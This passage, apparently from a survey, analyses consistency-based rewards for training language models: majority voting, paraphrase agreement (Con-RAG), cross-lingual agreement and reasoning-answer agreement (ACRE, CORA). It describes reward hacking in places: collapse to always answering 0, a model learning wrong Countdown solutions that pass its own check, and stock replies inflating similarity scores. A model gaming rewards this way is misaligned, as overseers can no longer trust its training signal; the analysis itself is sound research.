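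DistriTTRL also reduces the weight of questions whose answers vary too little. Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) developed it in *From the Inside Out* after comparing majority-vote and gold rewards on AIME 2024. Agreement rose much faster with majority voting, and accuracy levelled off once agreement had reached its limit, at around step 125. DistriTTRL counts the different answers to each question and shrinks the advantages when there are at most a tenth as many answers as samples. It also adjusts the vote using the model's confidence in each response relative to its confidence at earlier steps.

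CoRE changes how the vote itself works. Mehrish and Vascon (2026), in *CoRE*, connect responses that share a final answer, and make the connection stronger when their reasoning uses similar wording and the model was confident in both. An iterative procedure then finds the group of responses that support one another most strongly, and this group's answer becomes the label. Ignoring confidence, a correct group of n responses beats a larger wrong group of m only if

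c > c_w·(m − 1)/(n − 1)

where c and c_w are the average strengths of the connections in the correct and wrong groups. With 8 correct responses against 24 wrong ones, the correct group's connections must be about 3.3 times as strong. Similar wording alone can rarely achieve this. If the model is more confident in its correct responses, the required ratio falls, and Mehrish and Vascon calculate that at the confidence gap they observed, the 8 could beat the 24. If the model is more confident when it is wrong, CoRE makes matters worse.

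The three methods improved modestly on ordinary majority voting. Values are in percentage points, and the first two rows give average accuracy.

| Method | Tests | Majority voting | With the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTRL-Guard | Four mathematics sets, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 42.3 | 45.5 |
| DistriTTRL | Three mathematics sets, Qwen2.5-7B | 51.6 | 53.8 |
| CoRE | Gain over the untrained model, 42 combinations of model and test | 20.4 | 21.7 |

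TTRL-Guard's average gain was 5.1 points for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and 2.1 for Qwen3-4B. Its most striking result, an improvement from 15.6% to 24.1% on AIME 2025, amounts to fewer than three problems. In the DistriTTRL comparison, a model trained on the same test questions with their true answers reached 78.7%. Much of its lead could be memorization, but the gap suggests that better voting provides only a small part of the gain available from known answers. CoRE reached the final accuracy of majority voting in 54% to 70% fewer steps. Faster learning is useful if training stops early, but it does not show that a longer run would be stable.

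### Using the reasoning or a second wording

Zhang and colleagues' method, CoVo, examines how each response arrives at its answer. It splits the reasoning into steps and, after each one, computes the probability the model assigns to every final answer that appeared among the samples. Consistency is the share of steps at which the response's own answer is the most probable. Volatility is the position of the last step at which another answer is the most probable, divided by the number of steps. For example, if a response has ten steps, its own answer is the most probable at eight of them, and another answer is last the most probable at position 3, counting from zero, then its consistency is 0.8 and its volatility is 0.3.

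The simplest version of the reward averages consistency minus volatility over all responses that share an answer. Zhang and colleagues instead treat each response as an arrow, with consistency as its length and volatility as its angle, and use the length of the average arrow as the reward. This reduces the effect of outliers. It also makes the reward independent of the level of volatility when every response in the group has the same volatility. A separate bonus encourages less predictable reasoning so that the model keeps producing different answers to compare.

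On MATH-500, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct reached 51.2% with CoVo, compared with 51.8% when trained with GRPO on known answers and 47.0% before training. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct reached 68.2% with CoVo, slightly better than with GRPO on known answers. Before training, it scored 65.4% with worked examples in its prompt. These results are strong for a method that uses no labels, but both gains over the starting models were small.

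CoVo should be able to detect the start of a collapse like Qwen2.5-3B's. If some responses to the sucrose problem still answer 68.4 grams, a response that calculates 68.4 but ends with 0 will have low consistency. But once every response ends with 0, CoVo has no other answer to compare, so the consistency of each response is 1.

Co-Reward, a method in He and colleagues' survey, takes a second vote on a rephrased version of the question. Each response gets one point for each of the two majority answers it matches. If the first vote gives €96 and the second gives €100, both answers get one point, so the reward no longer favours an error that depends on the wording. A wrong answer still gets two points if it wins both votes, as happens when a model answers 0 to everything. He and colleagues list Co-Reward as an intrinsic reward but did not test it.

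These repairs can delay collapse by making a wrong answer less likely to win the vote or by weakening its effect. None of them removes the incentive to collapse, because a model that always gives the same answer still receives a high reward or, if the repair skips updates, no correction. In the experiments so far, training on a few dozen questions prevented collapse more reliably than changing the vote.

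### Checks that do not depend on agreement

A program that checks answers removes the incentive because its result does not depend on the model's preferences. For some problems, checking is much easier than solving. He and colleagues give the example of integration, where finding a formula can be difficult but a computer can test a proposed one numerically at a few points. Other programs can run code against tests or verify a formal proof. Training with such checks is a form of RLVR, so it has the same weaknesses, including graders that accept wrong answers.

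He and colleagues tested a less independent check on the Countdown game, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model proposed solutions and then judged them in response to a separate prompt, and its judgement served as the reward. This worked much better than an entropy reward. The share of rewards that agreed with the gold reward dropped at around step 200, as the model learned to produce wrong solutions that passed its own check, but the share recovered and stayed above one half.

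The results depended on how well the model followed instructions. The instruction-trained Qwen3-1.7B started above 60% accuracy and finished above 80% with either of two checking prompts. Its base version improved with only one of them. The experiment shows that a model can sometimes judge its answers well enough to learn from them. It does not directly test whether independent programs prevent collapse, because the model was both player and judge.

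A suitable check would have denied Qwen2.5-3B any reward for answering 0 to the sucrose problem. A program could convert the proposed mass into a concentration and compare it with the one in the question. But someone would have to write such a check for each type of problem, and many answers cannot be checked without already knowing the correct one.

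## Rewarding the same answer across paraphrases and languages

Majority-vote rewards usually compare answers that a model gives to the same prompt. A model trained this way could always answer €100 to one wording of the jacket question and €96 to another, and both groups of rollouts would earn the full reward. Co-Reward partly addresses this by adding a second vote on a rephrased question. The main purpose of the rewards in this section is to make a model's answers agree across prompts.

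### The case for comparing prompts

Pres and colleagues trace the gap to the form of the usual objective. Reinforcement learning normally maximizes

Σₓ E[R(x, y)]

where x is a prompt, y is a sampled response and R is the reward. Each term contains only one prompt, so the reward for an answer to one wording does not depend on the answers to the others. Their consistency function φ instead scores the answers to related prompts together.

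This argument is weaker for questions with one right answer than for questions with several acceptable ones. If R is 1 for €100 and 0 for anything else, a model that earns the full reward on every wording is also consistent. Pres and colleagues accept that separate training can lead to consistent behaviour when the data cover enough cases, but they argue that developers have nearly run out of easily obtained data. When several answers are acceptable, a bank's assistant might tell one customer to close a savings account online and another to do it by phone, and a grader that sees one response at a time would accept both.

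One objection is that writing a suitable φ for every kind of relation is as hard as the original problem. Pres and colleagues reply that checking whether two responses agree is easier than specifying the right response to every prompt. But someone still has to decide which prompts should receive the same answer, and a mistake in that decision would train the model to ignore a difference that matters.

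Earlier work on paraphrases mostly used supervised training, in which a model learns to reproduce given responses. ParaRel (2021) is a dataset for testing whether a model's factual answers stay the same when a prompt is reworded. The paper that introduced it also proposed a training loss to make those answers more consistent. *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta, 2025) describes two later methods. Chain of Guidance (CoG) generates variants of prompts and fine-tunes the model to give answers that agree in meaning. Consistency alignment training (CAT) first trains the model on reworded instructions and then aligns its responses to them.

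### Where a retrieval system becomes inconsistent

*Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025), by researchers at the bank Capital One and the University of Maryland, applies a cross-prompt reward to retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In a RAG system, a retriever finds documents related to a question, and a language model, called the generator, uses them to write an answer. Two wordings of the same question can lead to different answers because the retriever finds different documents or because the generator is sensitive to the wording itself.

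The researchers measure these causes separately. If R(pᵢ) is the set of documents retrieved for paraphrase pᵢ, retriever consistency is the average over all pairs of paraphrases of

|R(pᵢ) ∩ R(pⱼ)| / |R(pᵢ) ∪ R(pⱼ)|

Retriever consistency is 1 when two paraphrases retrieve the same documents and 0 when they share none. Generator consistency is the similarity of the answers when every paraphrase is given the documents retrieved for the original question. End-to-end consistency is the similarity of the answers when each paraphrase retrieves its own documents.

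The tests used five paraphrases per question, five Wikipedia passages per search and greedy decoding. A larger language model judged whether two answers conveyed the same information. The table gives the results, in percent, for Llama-3.1-8B before any consistency training.

| Dataset | Retriever | Generator | End-to-end |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 32.5 | 88.5 | 77.8 |
| HotpotQA | 46.0 | 71.9 | 62.5 |
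| 2Wiki | 52.4 | 76.4 | 65.5 |
| MuSiQue | 36.6 | 69.7 | 48.2 |
| ELI5 | 27.1 | 74.2 | 62.8 |
| Natural Questions | 38.9 | 68.2 | 53.2 |

The first four datasets have short answers, while ELI5 and Natural Questions call for longer ones. On TriviaQA, two paraphrases typically shared only two or three of their five passages, yet the answers agreed more often than on any other dataset, so different documents can evidently support the same answer.

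On Natural Questions, end-to-end consistency was 41.5% when paraphrases retrieved mostly different passages (an overlap below 0.2) and 64.9% when the overlap was above 0.5. Generator consistency hardly differed between these two groups (67.0% and 69.2%), so the questions with little overlap were not simply harder to answer consistently. Even with identical documents, almost a third of answer pairs disagreed.

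### A reward for similarity across wordings

Con-RAG, the system the researchers built, trains only the generator. Its algorithm, Paraphrased Set GRPO (PS-GRPO), samples g rollouts for each of n paraphrases. The reward for rollout j of paraphrase i is its average similarity to all the rollouts for the other paraphrases:

rᵢⱼ = (1 / ((n − 1)g)) Σᵤ≠ᵢ Σₘ sim(oᵢⱼ, oᵤₘ)

Here oᵢⱼ is the rollout and sim is a similarity score. The algorithm then computes GRPO advantages separately for each paraphrase.

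For example, the savings-account question might have two wordings, with two rollouts each. The first rollout for wording 1 has similarities of 0.8 and 0.6 to the rollouts for wording 2, so its reward is 0.7. The second has similarities of 0.2 and 0.4, so its reward is 0.3. The two rewards have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, which gives advantages of +1 and −1. The method never compares the two rollouts for wording 1 with each other.

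For short answers, this reward works like a vote among wordings. Suppose sim is 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise, and the jacket question has six wordings. If the model usually answers €96 to one wording and €100 to the other five, the reward pushes the answer to that one wording towards €100. If it usually answers €96 to four of the six, the reward pushes the answers to the other two towards €96. Training should therefore correct errors that depend on an unusual wording and reinforce errors that most wordings produce.

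Unlike a majority-vote reward, this one gives partial credit to the second most common answer. In the earlier 4–3–1 split, where the correct answer had three votes, the majority-vote advantages were +1, −1 and −1. If the other wordings produce the same split, PS-GRPO with exact matching gives +0.77, −0.26 and −2.32. Training still discourages the correct answer, but less than the rare one.

Comparing every rollout with every other is slow. Training uses six paraphrases with four rollouts each, so the full reward needs 480 comparisons per question. The researchers instead compare each rollout with one random rollout from each of three other paraphrases, which takes 72 comparisons and gives the same expected reward. On Natural Questions, judged end-to-end consistency was almost the same with one comparison per rollout (60.5%) as with 25 (59.8%), so sampling seems to lose little.

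When the right answer is available, the reward can include it:

r = α·r_cons + γ·Acc

where r_cons is the similarity reward and Acc is token F1, a measure of how many words the response shares with the known answer. The researchers set both weights to 1. Suppose again that answers either match or do not, and that a share s of the comparison rollouts are correct while the rest all give the same wrong answer. A correct rollout then earns 1 + s and the common wrong answer earns 1 − s. The correct answer wins unless s is zero, in which case the two tie.

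### Results with and without known answers

The next table compares Llama-3.1-8B before and after Con-RAG training. Accuracy means exact match with the known answer for the four short-answer datasets, and a language model's judgment for ELI5 and Natural Questions. Training used known answers only for the short-answer datasets.

| Dataset | Accuracy (%) | Judged end-to-end consistency (%) |
|---|---|---|
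| TriviaQA | 56 → 77 | 77.8 → 91.3 |
| HotpotQA | 37 → 45 | 62.5 → 73.6 |
| 2Wiki | 28 → 39 | 65.5 → 77.8 |
| MuSiQue | 8 → 23 | 48.2 → 72.3 |
| ELI5 | 74 → 78 | 62.8 → 72.7 |
| Natural Questions | 61 → 59 | 53.2 → 59.3 |

Part of the gain in exact match comes from shorter answers. Exact match rejects "It was Paris" if the stored answer is "Paris". A looser measure, relaxed match, counts a response as correct if it contains the stored answer. On TriviaQA, relaxed match rose by 9 points and exact match by 21. On 2Wiki, they rose by 3 and 11.

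The paper gives no error bars. Nearly all the accuracy figures for the experiments in the table are whole percentages, which suggests about 100 test questions per dataset. With 100 questions, an accuracy near 60% has a standard error of about 5 points. The 21-point gain on TriviaQA is far too large to be due to chance, but the changes on ELI5 and Natural Questions could easily be. For the two datasets with longer answers, the safest conclusion is that training made the answers more consistent without an obvious loss of accuracy.

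A smaller experiment separated the two parts of the reward. The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-3B on TriviaQA with each part alone and with both.

| Reward | Exact match | Relaxed match | End-to-end consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 42.0 | 58.0 | 73.0 |
| Consistency only | 51.5 | 59.0 | 79.0 |
| Accuracy only | 54.0 | 60.4 | 75.0 |
| Both | 60.0 | 68.0 | 81.8 |

The researchers cite the rise in exact match from 42.0% to 51.5% as evidence that rewarding consistency alone improves accuracy. But relaxed match rose by only one point, so the model seems mainly to have learned to state the same answers more briefly. Rewarding both consistency and accuracy is more promising, because it raised relaxed match by 10 points, compared with 2.4 for rewarding accuracy alone. If that difference holds up in a larger test, rewarding agreement between wordings helps when the model is also rewarded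 for matching known answers, even though it does little by itself.

Even the consistency-only reward may have depended on known answers. For short-answer questions, the researchers showed the correct answer to the model that wrote the paraphrases. Without it, paraphrases changed meaning, such as when a question about someone's nationality became one about ethnic background. Exact match on HotpotQA paraphrases also fell from 36.4% to 27.4%. Rewarding identical answers to questions like these would teach the model being trained to confuse them. The paraphrases for ELI5 and Natural Questions did not use known answers, so those results are better evidence for training without labels.

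On Natural Questions, the researchers also compared Con-RAG with ordinary GRPO that rewarded word overlap with a reference answer. Con-RAG had higher judged accuracy (59% versus 52%) and consistency (59.3% versus 47.5%). Ordinary GRPO performed worse than no training on both measures, so overlap with a single reference was a poor way to reward correct long answers. The comparison therefore doesn't show that rewarding agreement works better than rewarding correctness.

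The supervised methods have a similar weakness. On ELI5 with Qwen-2.5-3B, judged end-to-end consistency was 35.3% before training. It fell to 20.4% with CoG and 25.5% with CAT, while Con-RAG raised it to 42.8%. The supervised methods probably reduced consistency because they train each answer towards a particular reference text without measuring whether answers to related prompts agree.

The accuracy figures for the same model on ELI5 are hard to interpret. Con-RAG raised judged accuracy from 38% to 58%, but the untrained model reached 52% when sampled at a temperature of 0.5 instead of 0. A version of Con-RAG that rewarded only identical answers reached 49%, even though this reward should have taught the model very little, because long answers are almost never identical.

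### Word overlap as a stand-in for meaning

Con-RAG measures similarity with BLEU, a score designed for machine translation. BLEU-1 is the share of words in one text that also appear in the other, with a penalty for texts that are too short. BLEU-2 also counts matching pairs of neighbouring words. Con-RAG uses BLEU-1 for short answers and BLEU-2 for long ones.

These scores can be badly wrong about meaning. Compare "You can close the account online" with two other sentences:

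| Sentence | BLEU-1 | BLEU-2 |
|---|---|---|
| You cannot close the account online | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Use the website to shut it down | 0.14 | 0 |

The sentence that contradicts the original gets a much higher BLEU score than the one that agrees with it. A reward based on BLEU therefore encourages the model to settle on one phrasing, possibly without making the content agree.

The researchers tested this by replacing BLEU with BERTScore, which compares numerical representations of words and so gives credit for synonyms. On Natural Questions, answers to paraphrased questions then shared fewer words, and the BLEU score between them fell from 22.8 to 18.5. Judged consistency stayed about the same (59.3% with BLEU and 60.1% with BERTScore), as did judged accuracy. The model can therefore give answers that agree in content without being forced to use the same words. BLEU needs less computation,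 since BERTScore requires another neural network and increased GPU power use by 37%.

Both scores probably work because answers to the same question that share many words usually agree. The result does not show that either score can detect a contradiction. Two answers can share most of their words and still give opposite advice because of one "not", which matters most in banking or medicine.

### Stock answers and the KL penalty

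A model could earn a high similarity reward by giving every question the same vague reply. When the reward uses known answers, its accuracy term discourages this, and the researchers used no KL penalty. For long answers they had no accuracy term, so they added a KL penalty with a weight β of 0.05.

The factor exp(r/β) from the sharpening theorem roughly shows how strong this penalty is. With β = 0.05, if one response's reward is 0.1 higher than another's, its probability relative to the other grows by a factor of about 7. If the difference is 0.8, the factor is about 9 million. The penalty can restrain small gains in word overlap, but it would do little to stop the model from giving the same stock reply to every wording, unless the original model almost never produced that reply.

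Neither the long-answer runs nor the TriviaQA run that rewarded only consistency collapsed. According to the researchers, the TriviaQA run had no KL penalty, which suggests that the penalty was not the only thing preventing collapse. Training lasted only four passes through the data, and majority-vote training sometimes collapses after a similar period, so longer runs would be a better test.

Training on one dataset and testing on the other is a better check for stock answers. After training on Natural Questions, Llama-3.1-8B matched the untrained model's judged accuracy on ELI5 (74%) and was more consistent (69.5% versus 62.8%). After training on ELI5, its accuracy on Natural Questions fell from 61% to 57%, while its consistency rose from 53.2% to 56.8%. If the model had merely learned replies suited to one dataset, its accuracy on the other should have dropped much further.

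The researchers recommend choosing β by judged accuracy on a separate set of questions, because the consistency reward always favours a weaker penalty. They also list warning signs, including shorter responses and word overlap that rises while judged agreement falls.

They acknowledge that the method can make a model consistently wrong, but argue that this is better than being wrong in several different ways. This is debatable, because a user who gets two different answers has a reason to check them. Some methods for detecting invented facts also sample several answers and measure how much their meanings differ. A model that gives the same wrong answer however the question is worded would pass such a test.

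### Does entropy measure information?

Prabhune and colleagues tried to prevent uninformative answers by adding a "helpfulness" reward. They trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on questions about jobs and investments, each in a male and a female version. For a response r, they computed

H(r) = −Σᵥ p(v) log p(v)

where p(v) is the share of the symbols in the text that are v. This is different from the entropy of the policy, because it describes the finished text and not the model's uncertainty while writing it. The helpfulness reward is H(r), rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The stability reward for a pair of responses a and b is

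F = 1 − |H(a) − H(b)| / (largest gap)

and the total is a weighted average of the two. In effect, the method asks for high entropy in both responses and a small difference between them.

Entropy in this sense measures how evenly a text uses its symbols, which has little to do with whether the text is informative. "Buy bonds, not shares" and "Buy shares, not bonds" give opposite advice but contain the same words, so their entropies are essentially equal and they earn the full stability score. A model could also recommend engineering to men and nursing to women without losing any reward, as long as the two texts had similar symbol counts. Shuffling a response into nonsense would not change its helpfulness score either.

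Even on this measure, there was little inconsistency to remove. For job questions, the average entropy before training was 4.56 for the male versions and 4.62 for the female versions, and afterwards it was 4.56 for both. For investment questions, the male and female averages were 4.35 and 4.56 before training and 4.45 and 4.48 after. Neither difference was statistically significant before training (p = 0.07 for jobs and p = 0.16 for investments). Among the 51 individual questions, the difference was significant at the 5% level for three before training and two after, and chance alone would produce two or three.

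Prabhune and colleagues acknowledge that entropy may not capture qualities that users value, and suggest measuring semantic similarity or shared facts in future work. They also point out that some personal details should affect an answer. For instance, medical advice can properly depend on age or pregnancy. The designer has to separate relevant details from irrelevant ones when choosing which prompts to pair, because a consistency reward can't do this by itself.

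### Agreement between languages

Translations are a special kind of paraphrase, because a model often has much more training data in one language than in another. Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2026), in *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models*, used this difference to train models without known answers. Their method starts with mathematics questions in English and asks the model itself to translate them. The model then answers each version several times. For an answer y, the reward is

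log q(y)

where q(y) is the share of answers equal to y in a target group. The target can be the model's answers in the same language, in English, or in all languages combined.

Suppose the model answers the jacket question correctly in 80% of English rollouts and 30% of Swahili ones, and answers €96 in all the rest. If these are the only two languages, the Swahili rollouts earn the following rewards.

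| Target | €100 | €96 |
|---|---|---|
| Swahili answers | −1.20 | −0.36 |
| English answers | −0.22 | −1.61 |
| Both combined | −0.60 | −0.80 |

Training strengthens the error when Swahili is its own target. The English-only target favours the correct answer by a wide margin, and the target that uses both languages favours it by a narrow one.

Elhady and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct on 1,000 questions from GSM8K, using GRPO and 32 rollouts per question in each language. They tested the models on MGSM, which has 250 similar problems translated by people. With the combined target, average accuracy rose from 33.1% to 40.9% for the model with 1.5 billion parameters, from 44.2% to 59.3% for the 7-billion model and from 55.2% to 76.9% for the 14-billion model. A separate comparison of the targets gave these gains in percentage points:

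| Target | 1.5 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Same language | +5.6 | +4.6 |
| English | +7.3 | +16.8 |
| All languages | +7.8 | +15.4 |

For the 7-billion-parameter model, agreement between languages helped much more than agreement within each language. This would make sense if many of the model's errors were specific to one language, because answers in other languages could then correct them.

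Better mathematical reasoning may not explain all of the improvement. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 37.4% in Russian and 40.2% in Spanish, below the 1.5-billion-parameter model's 46.5% and 48.8%. A larger model from the same family should not be worse at arithmetic, so something else, perhaps the format or language of its responses, was probably lowering its scores. After training, it scored 76.0% in Russian and 72.4% in Spanish. In English, where its initial score had looked normal, it improved only from 78.6% to 81.8%.

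Another experiment makes it harder to tell how much the cross-lingual comparison contributed. When Elhady and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on Bengali alone, its accuracy in the languages it had not trained on rose by an average of 15.6 points, about as much as when it trained on all the languages. With only Bengali in training, the combined target is the same as the same-language target, so the reward could not have compared answers across languages.

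The method also depends on accurate translation. If the model mistranslates a number, it is rewarded for giving the same answer to two different problems. Training on human translations of MGSM questions increased the gain for the 1.5-billion-parameter model from 7.8 to 10.4 points but made no difference for the 14-billion-parameter model. Better translation may explain the smaller model's larger gain, but the human-translated questions also came from the same benchmark as the test.

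Accuracy fell in some languages, from 19.8% to 17.6% in Swahili for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 52.4% to 50.3% in English for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. With 250 problems per language, changes of about two points could be due to chance. Still, the larger model's failure to improve in Swahili suggests that rewarding agreement cannot help much when the model has little ability in the language.

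### Combining preferences without rollouts

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency*, define a model as cross-lingually consistent if two ways of answering a prompt give nearly the same distribution of answers. The model can answer the prompt directly, or it can answer a translation of the prompt in another language and have that answer translated back. The definition allows one distribution to be sharper than the other, because translation adds randomness.

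Their objective rewards answers that are likely on the round trip and penalizes KL distance from the original model. If translation is perfect, the best policy is

π*(y | x) ∝ ρ(y | x) · ρ(y′ | x′)^β

where ρ is the original model, x′ and y′ are the translations of the prompt and answer, and β sets how strongly the other language influences this one. Each language has its own β.

For two possible answers, this amounts to multiplying odds. In the jacket example, the odds of €100 against €96 are 4 to 1 in English and 3 to 7 in Swahili. If both values of β are 1, the new odds are 12 to 7 in both languages, a 63% probability of €100. The designer can keep English closer to its original odds by setting its β to 1/2 and raising the Swahili β to 2. The probability of €100 is then 72% in English and 87% in Swahili. Liu and colleagues prove that the result is exactly consistent, by their definition,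 whenever the two values of β multiply to 1 and translation is perfect.

Reaching this optimum with reinforcement learning would require new rollouts at every step. Direct consistency optimization (DCO) avoids them by using the formula for the best policy. It computes each candidate answer's target score from the original model, then trains the new model to match it. DCO therefore uses supervised training to solve a reinforcement learning problem, much as DPO does for human preferences.

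Liu and colleagues tested DCO on MMMLU, a set of multiple-choice general-knowledge questions that human translators put into 14 languages. The table shows each model's original scores and how they changed after DCO training without human-annotated answers.

| Model | Consistency across languages | English accuracy | Accuracy in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 68.6 (+10.6) | 72.5 (+4.0) | 58.1 (+9.6) |
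| Gemma3-12B | 73.6 (+6.5) | 70.1 (+0.9) | 62.3 (+2.5) |
| Qwen3-14B | 76.1 (+2.7) | 76.6 (+0.4) | 67.3 (+1.3) |
| Aya-Expanse-8B | 72.2 (+5.3) | 59.8 (+0.5) | 52.9 (+0.5) |
| Llama3.1-8B | 60.9 (+9.4) | 57.3 (+7.5) | 45.8 (+7.6) |

Accuracy rose in every case, including in English, but by very different amounts. Aya-Expanse-8B became clearly more consistent but hardly more accurate, so its responses in different languages may have converged on wrong answers about as often as on right ones.

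Liu and colleagues also trained versions of the models on human-annotated answers. For Llama3.1-8B, DPO then raised consistency by 10.1 points and DCO by 13.8, but the two methods improved accuracy by similar amounts.

### When the stronger language is wrong

The methods that help a weak language learn from a strong one can also spread the strong language's errors. If the jacket example is reversed, the model gives the wrong answer, €96, in 80% of English rollouts and the correct one in 70% of Swahili rollouts. With English as the target, Elhady and colleagues' reward then pushes Swahili towards €96. Under DCO with both values of β at 1, the probability of €96 becomes 63% in both languages. Raising the Swahili β to 2 protects English from Swahili's errors but makes Swahili more vulnerable to errors in English. In this example, the probability of €96 in Swahili, originally 30%, becomes 87%.

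Combining answers from many languages reduces the influence of any one language, but the model can make the same error in several of them. If it wrongly adds the discount back when answering in English, German, French and Spanish, training on the combined target will teach it to make the same mistake in Swahili. Agreement across many languages is weaker evidence than it appears, because the same weights produce all the answers.

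In Elhady and colleagues' experiments, the benefits outweighed this drawback on average. English was the best target for the 7-billion-parameter model, even though the model initially got about 21% of the MGSM problems wrong in English. It was at least 18 percentage points more accurate in English than in any other language, so the English answer was usually the right one to follow. The researchers prefer the combined target for models and subjects where English has no such lead.

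Mathematics is also a favourable case because the answer does not depend on the language of the question. But someone who asks in German which number to call for an ambulance probably needs 112, while someone who asks in Japanese probably needs 119. A reward for identical answers would penalise this useful difference, and the model would probably learn to give everyone the answer from the language with the most training data.

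Average accuracy can hide these losses. A direct test would be to find questions that a model answers correctly in a weaker language but incorrectly in English, train the model for consistency, and count how many of those questions it then gets wrong in both languages.

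## Paying for consistency only when the answer is correct

A designer who knows the correct answers can avoid rewarding repeated mistakes by rewarding agreement only when the answer is correct. Summing separate rewards for accuracy and agreement, as Con-RAG does, doesn't prevent this problem, because a consistent error still receives some reward.

Let C be 1 if a response to the jacket question answers €100, and 0 otherwise. Let A be 1 if the response passes a consistency test, such as giving the same answer when the options are in a different order, and 0 otherwise. The table compares three ways to combine C and A.

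| Response | Sum: C + 0.5A | Bonus if correct: C(1 + 0.5A) | Product: C·A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, consistent | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Correct, inconsistent | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong, consistent | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, inconsistent | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Lowering the weight on A does not make the sum safe under GRPO. Suppose all eight rollouts are wrong and six are consistent. With a weight of λ, the consistent rollouts get a reward of λ and the other two get 0. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which cancels λ, so each consistent error has an advantage of +0.58 and each inconsistent one −1.73, whether λ is 0.5 or 0.01. With the bonus or the product, all eight rewards are zero, so the question has no effect on the update.

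The product's disadvantage is that it rarely rewards the model. If consistency means being correct under two orderings, and a model has an independent 20% chance of being correct under each, only 4% of its attempts are rewarded. A group of eight attempts then has about a 28% chance of containing at least one rewarded attempt, compared with 83% for ordinary RLVR. The bonus avoids this problem because it still rewards correct answers that fail the consistency test.

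### Reasoning that contradicts the answer

The consistency test can also check whether the written reasoning supports the final answer. In *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied this in a model that answers multiple-choice questions about images and videos. They started with a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that had learned from worked solutions, then trained it with GRPO and a reward for correct answers. GPT-4o-mini judged whether the reasoning in each response agreed with the answer. The table includes their method, ACRE, and gives results in percent for MathVista (mathematics questions with images) and MMVU (expert-level questions about videos).

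| Training | MathVista accuracy | MathVista agreement | MMVU accuracy | MMVU agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked solutions | 68.0 | 85.2 | 61.3 | 82.3 |
| Then GRPO | 70.4 | 81.3 | 60.8 | 79.7 |
| Then ACRE instead | 71.5 | 87.5 | 65.6 | 82.8 |

GRPO raised average accuracy from 61.1% to 61.5% on three video benchmarks and from 56.8% to 58.3% on two mathematics benchmarks, but agreement fell on both sets where the researchers measured it. Human experts also found less agreement after GRPO, but they checked only 50 responses per benchmark, and the number showing agreement fell by three on MathVista and two on MMVU.

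In these mismatches, the reasoning can be correct even when the answer is wrong. Huang and colleagues found that 18.4% of MMVU responses from Video-R1-7B, another model trained with reinforcement learning, had correct reasoning and a wrong answer, while only 2.5% had wrong reasoning and a correct answer. A reward based only on the answer penalizes the correct reasoning in the first group.

ACRE (Answer-Consistent Reinforcement Learning) tests each response by shuffling the answer options and having the model answer again, given the same question, image or video, and reasoning. If the reasoning on the jacket question ends with "€100, so option A" and the shuffle moves €100 to option C, a model that follows the content will choose C, while one that copies the letter will choose A.

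Copying the letter seems to be common. Before reinforcement learning, the model chose the option with the same content in 31.4% of cases on MMVU and 5.9% on TempCompass, another video benchmark. Random guessing among four options would give 25%. GRPO raised these figures to 49.8% and 10.4%, even though it reduced agreement as rated by the judge. ACRE raised them further, to 74.6% and 17.3%.

ACRE adds a consistency term to the usual reward. The totals below assume that a correct first answer earns 1 and omit small terms for format and length.

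| First answer | Answer after shuffling | Consistency term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 1 | 2 |
| Correct | Wrong | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Wrong | Correct | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Wrong | Same wrong option | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Wrong | Different wrong option | 0 | 0 |

A response with sound reasoning but the wrong final letter can now receive 0.9 instead of nothing. But ACRE also gives 0.3 for a consistent wrong answer, so it only partly follows the principle. Huang and colleagues found that removing this reward lowered MMVU accuracy from 65.6% to 64.3%, and raising it to 0.5 lowered accuracy to 62.9%. They suggest that a small reward for agreement stabilizes learning. They report one score per setting, so the 1.3-point difference could be due to chance. Even without this reward, ACRE was 3.5 points more accurate than GRPO.

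ACRE outscored GRPO by an average of 2.2 points on video and 1.5 on mathematics. Most of the video gain came from MMVU, where ACRE led by 4.8 points, compared with 1.5 on TempCompass and 0.3 on VideoMME. Huang and colleagues also used MMVU to compare reward weights, so the average probably overstates the benefit on new video questions. The mathematics result has better support, because ACRE still led by 1.5 and 1.2 points on the two mathematics benchmarks when they trained both methods only on videos. The extra test increased training time by 24%.

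### A separate reward for agreement

Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026) reward agreement between reasoning and answer in *CORA*, whether or not the answer is correct. They trained four Qwen vision-language models with ordinary RLVR and collected about 719,000 responses, which GPT-5 labelled as consistent or inconsistent. Inconsistent responses persisted throughout training and often became more common. The researchers then used about 90,000 of the labelled responses to train and test a small text classifier, which matched GPT-5's labels 87% of the time overall and 81% on mathematics. The reward is the classifier's estimated probability that a response is consistent.

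CORA normalizes the two rewards separately before adding them:

advantage = α·(task advantage) + β·(consistency advantage)

The task reward covers correctness and format. When every rollout in a group is wrong but correctly formatted, the task advantage is zero, and consistent errors still receive a positive total advantage. The weight β limits the size of that total, because CORA applies β after dividing by the standard deviation. Cao and colleagues set α to 1 and β to 0.5 for mathematics and puzzles, and β to 0.05 for spatial questions.

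They also tried adding the rewards before normalizing. The table gives accuracy followed by the rate of inconsistency, both in percent, for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Benchmark | No consistency reward | Simple sum | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVBench | 77.8 / 8.1 | 76.1 / 1.2 | 78.2 / 7.4 |
| MathVision | 13.0 / 15.8 | 14.1 / 10.6 | 17.0 / 8.3 |
| MathVista | 67.9 / 9.9 | 68.1 / 0.5 | 69.3 / 6.5 |
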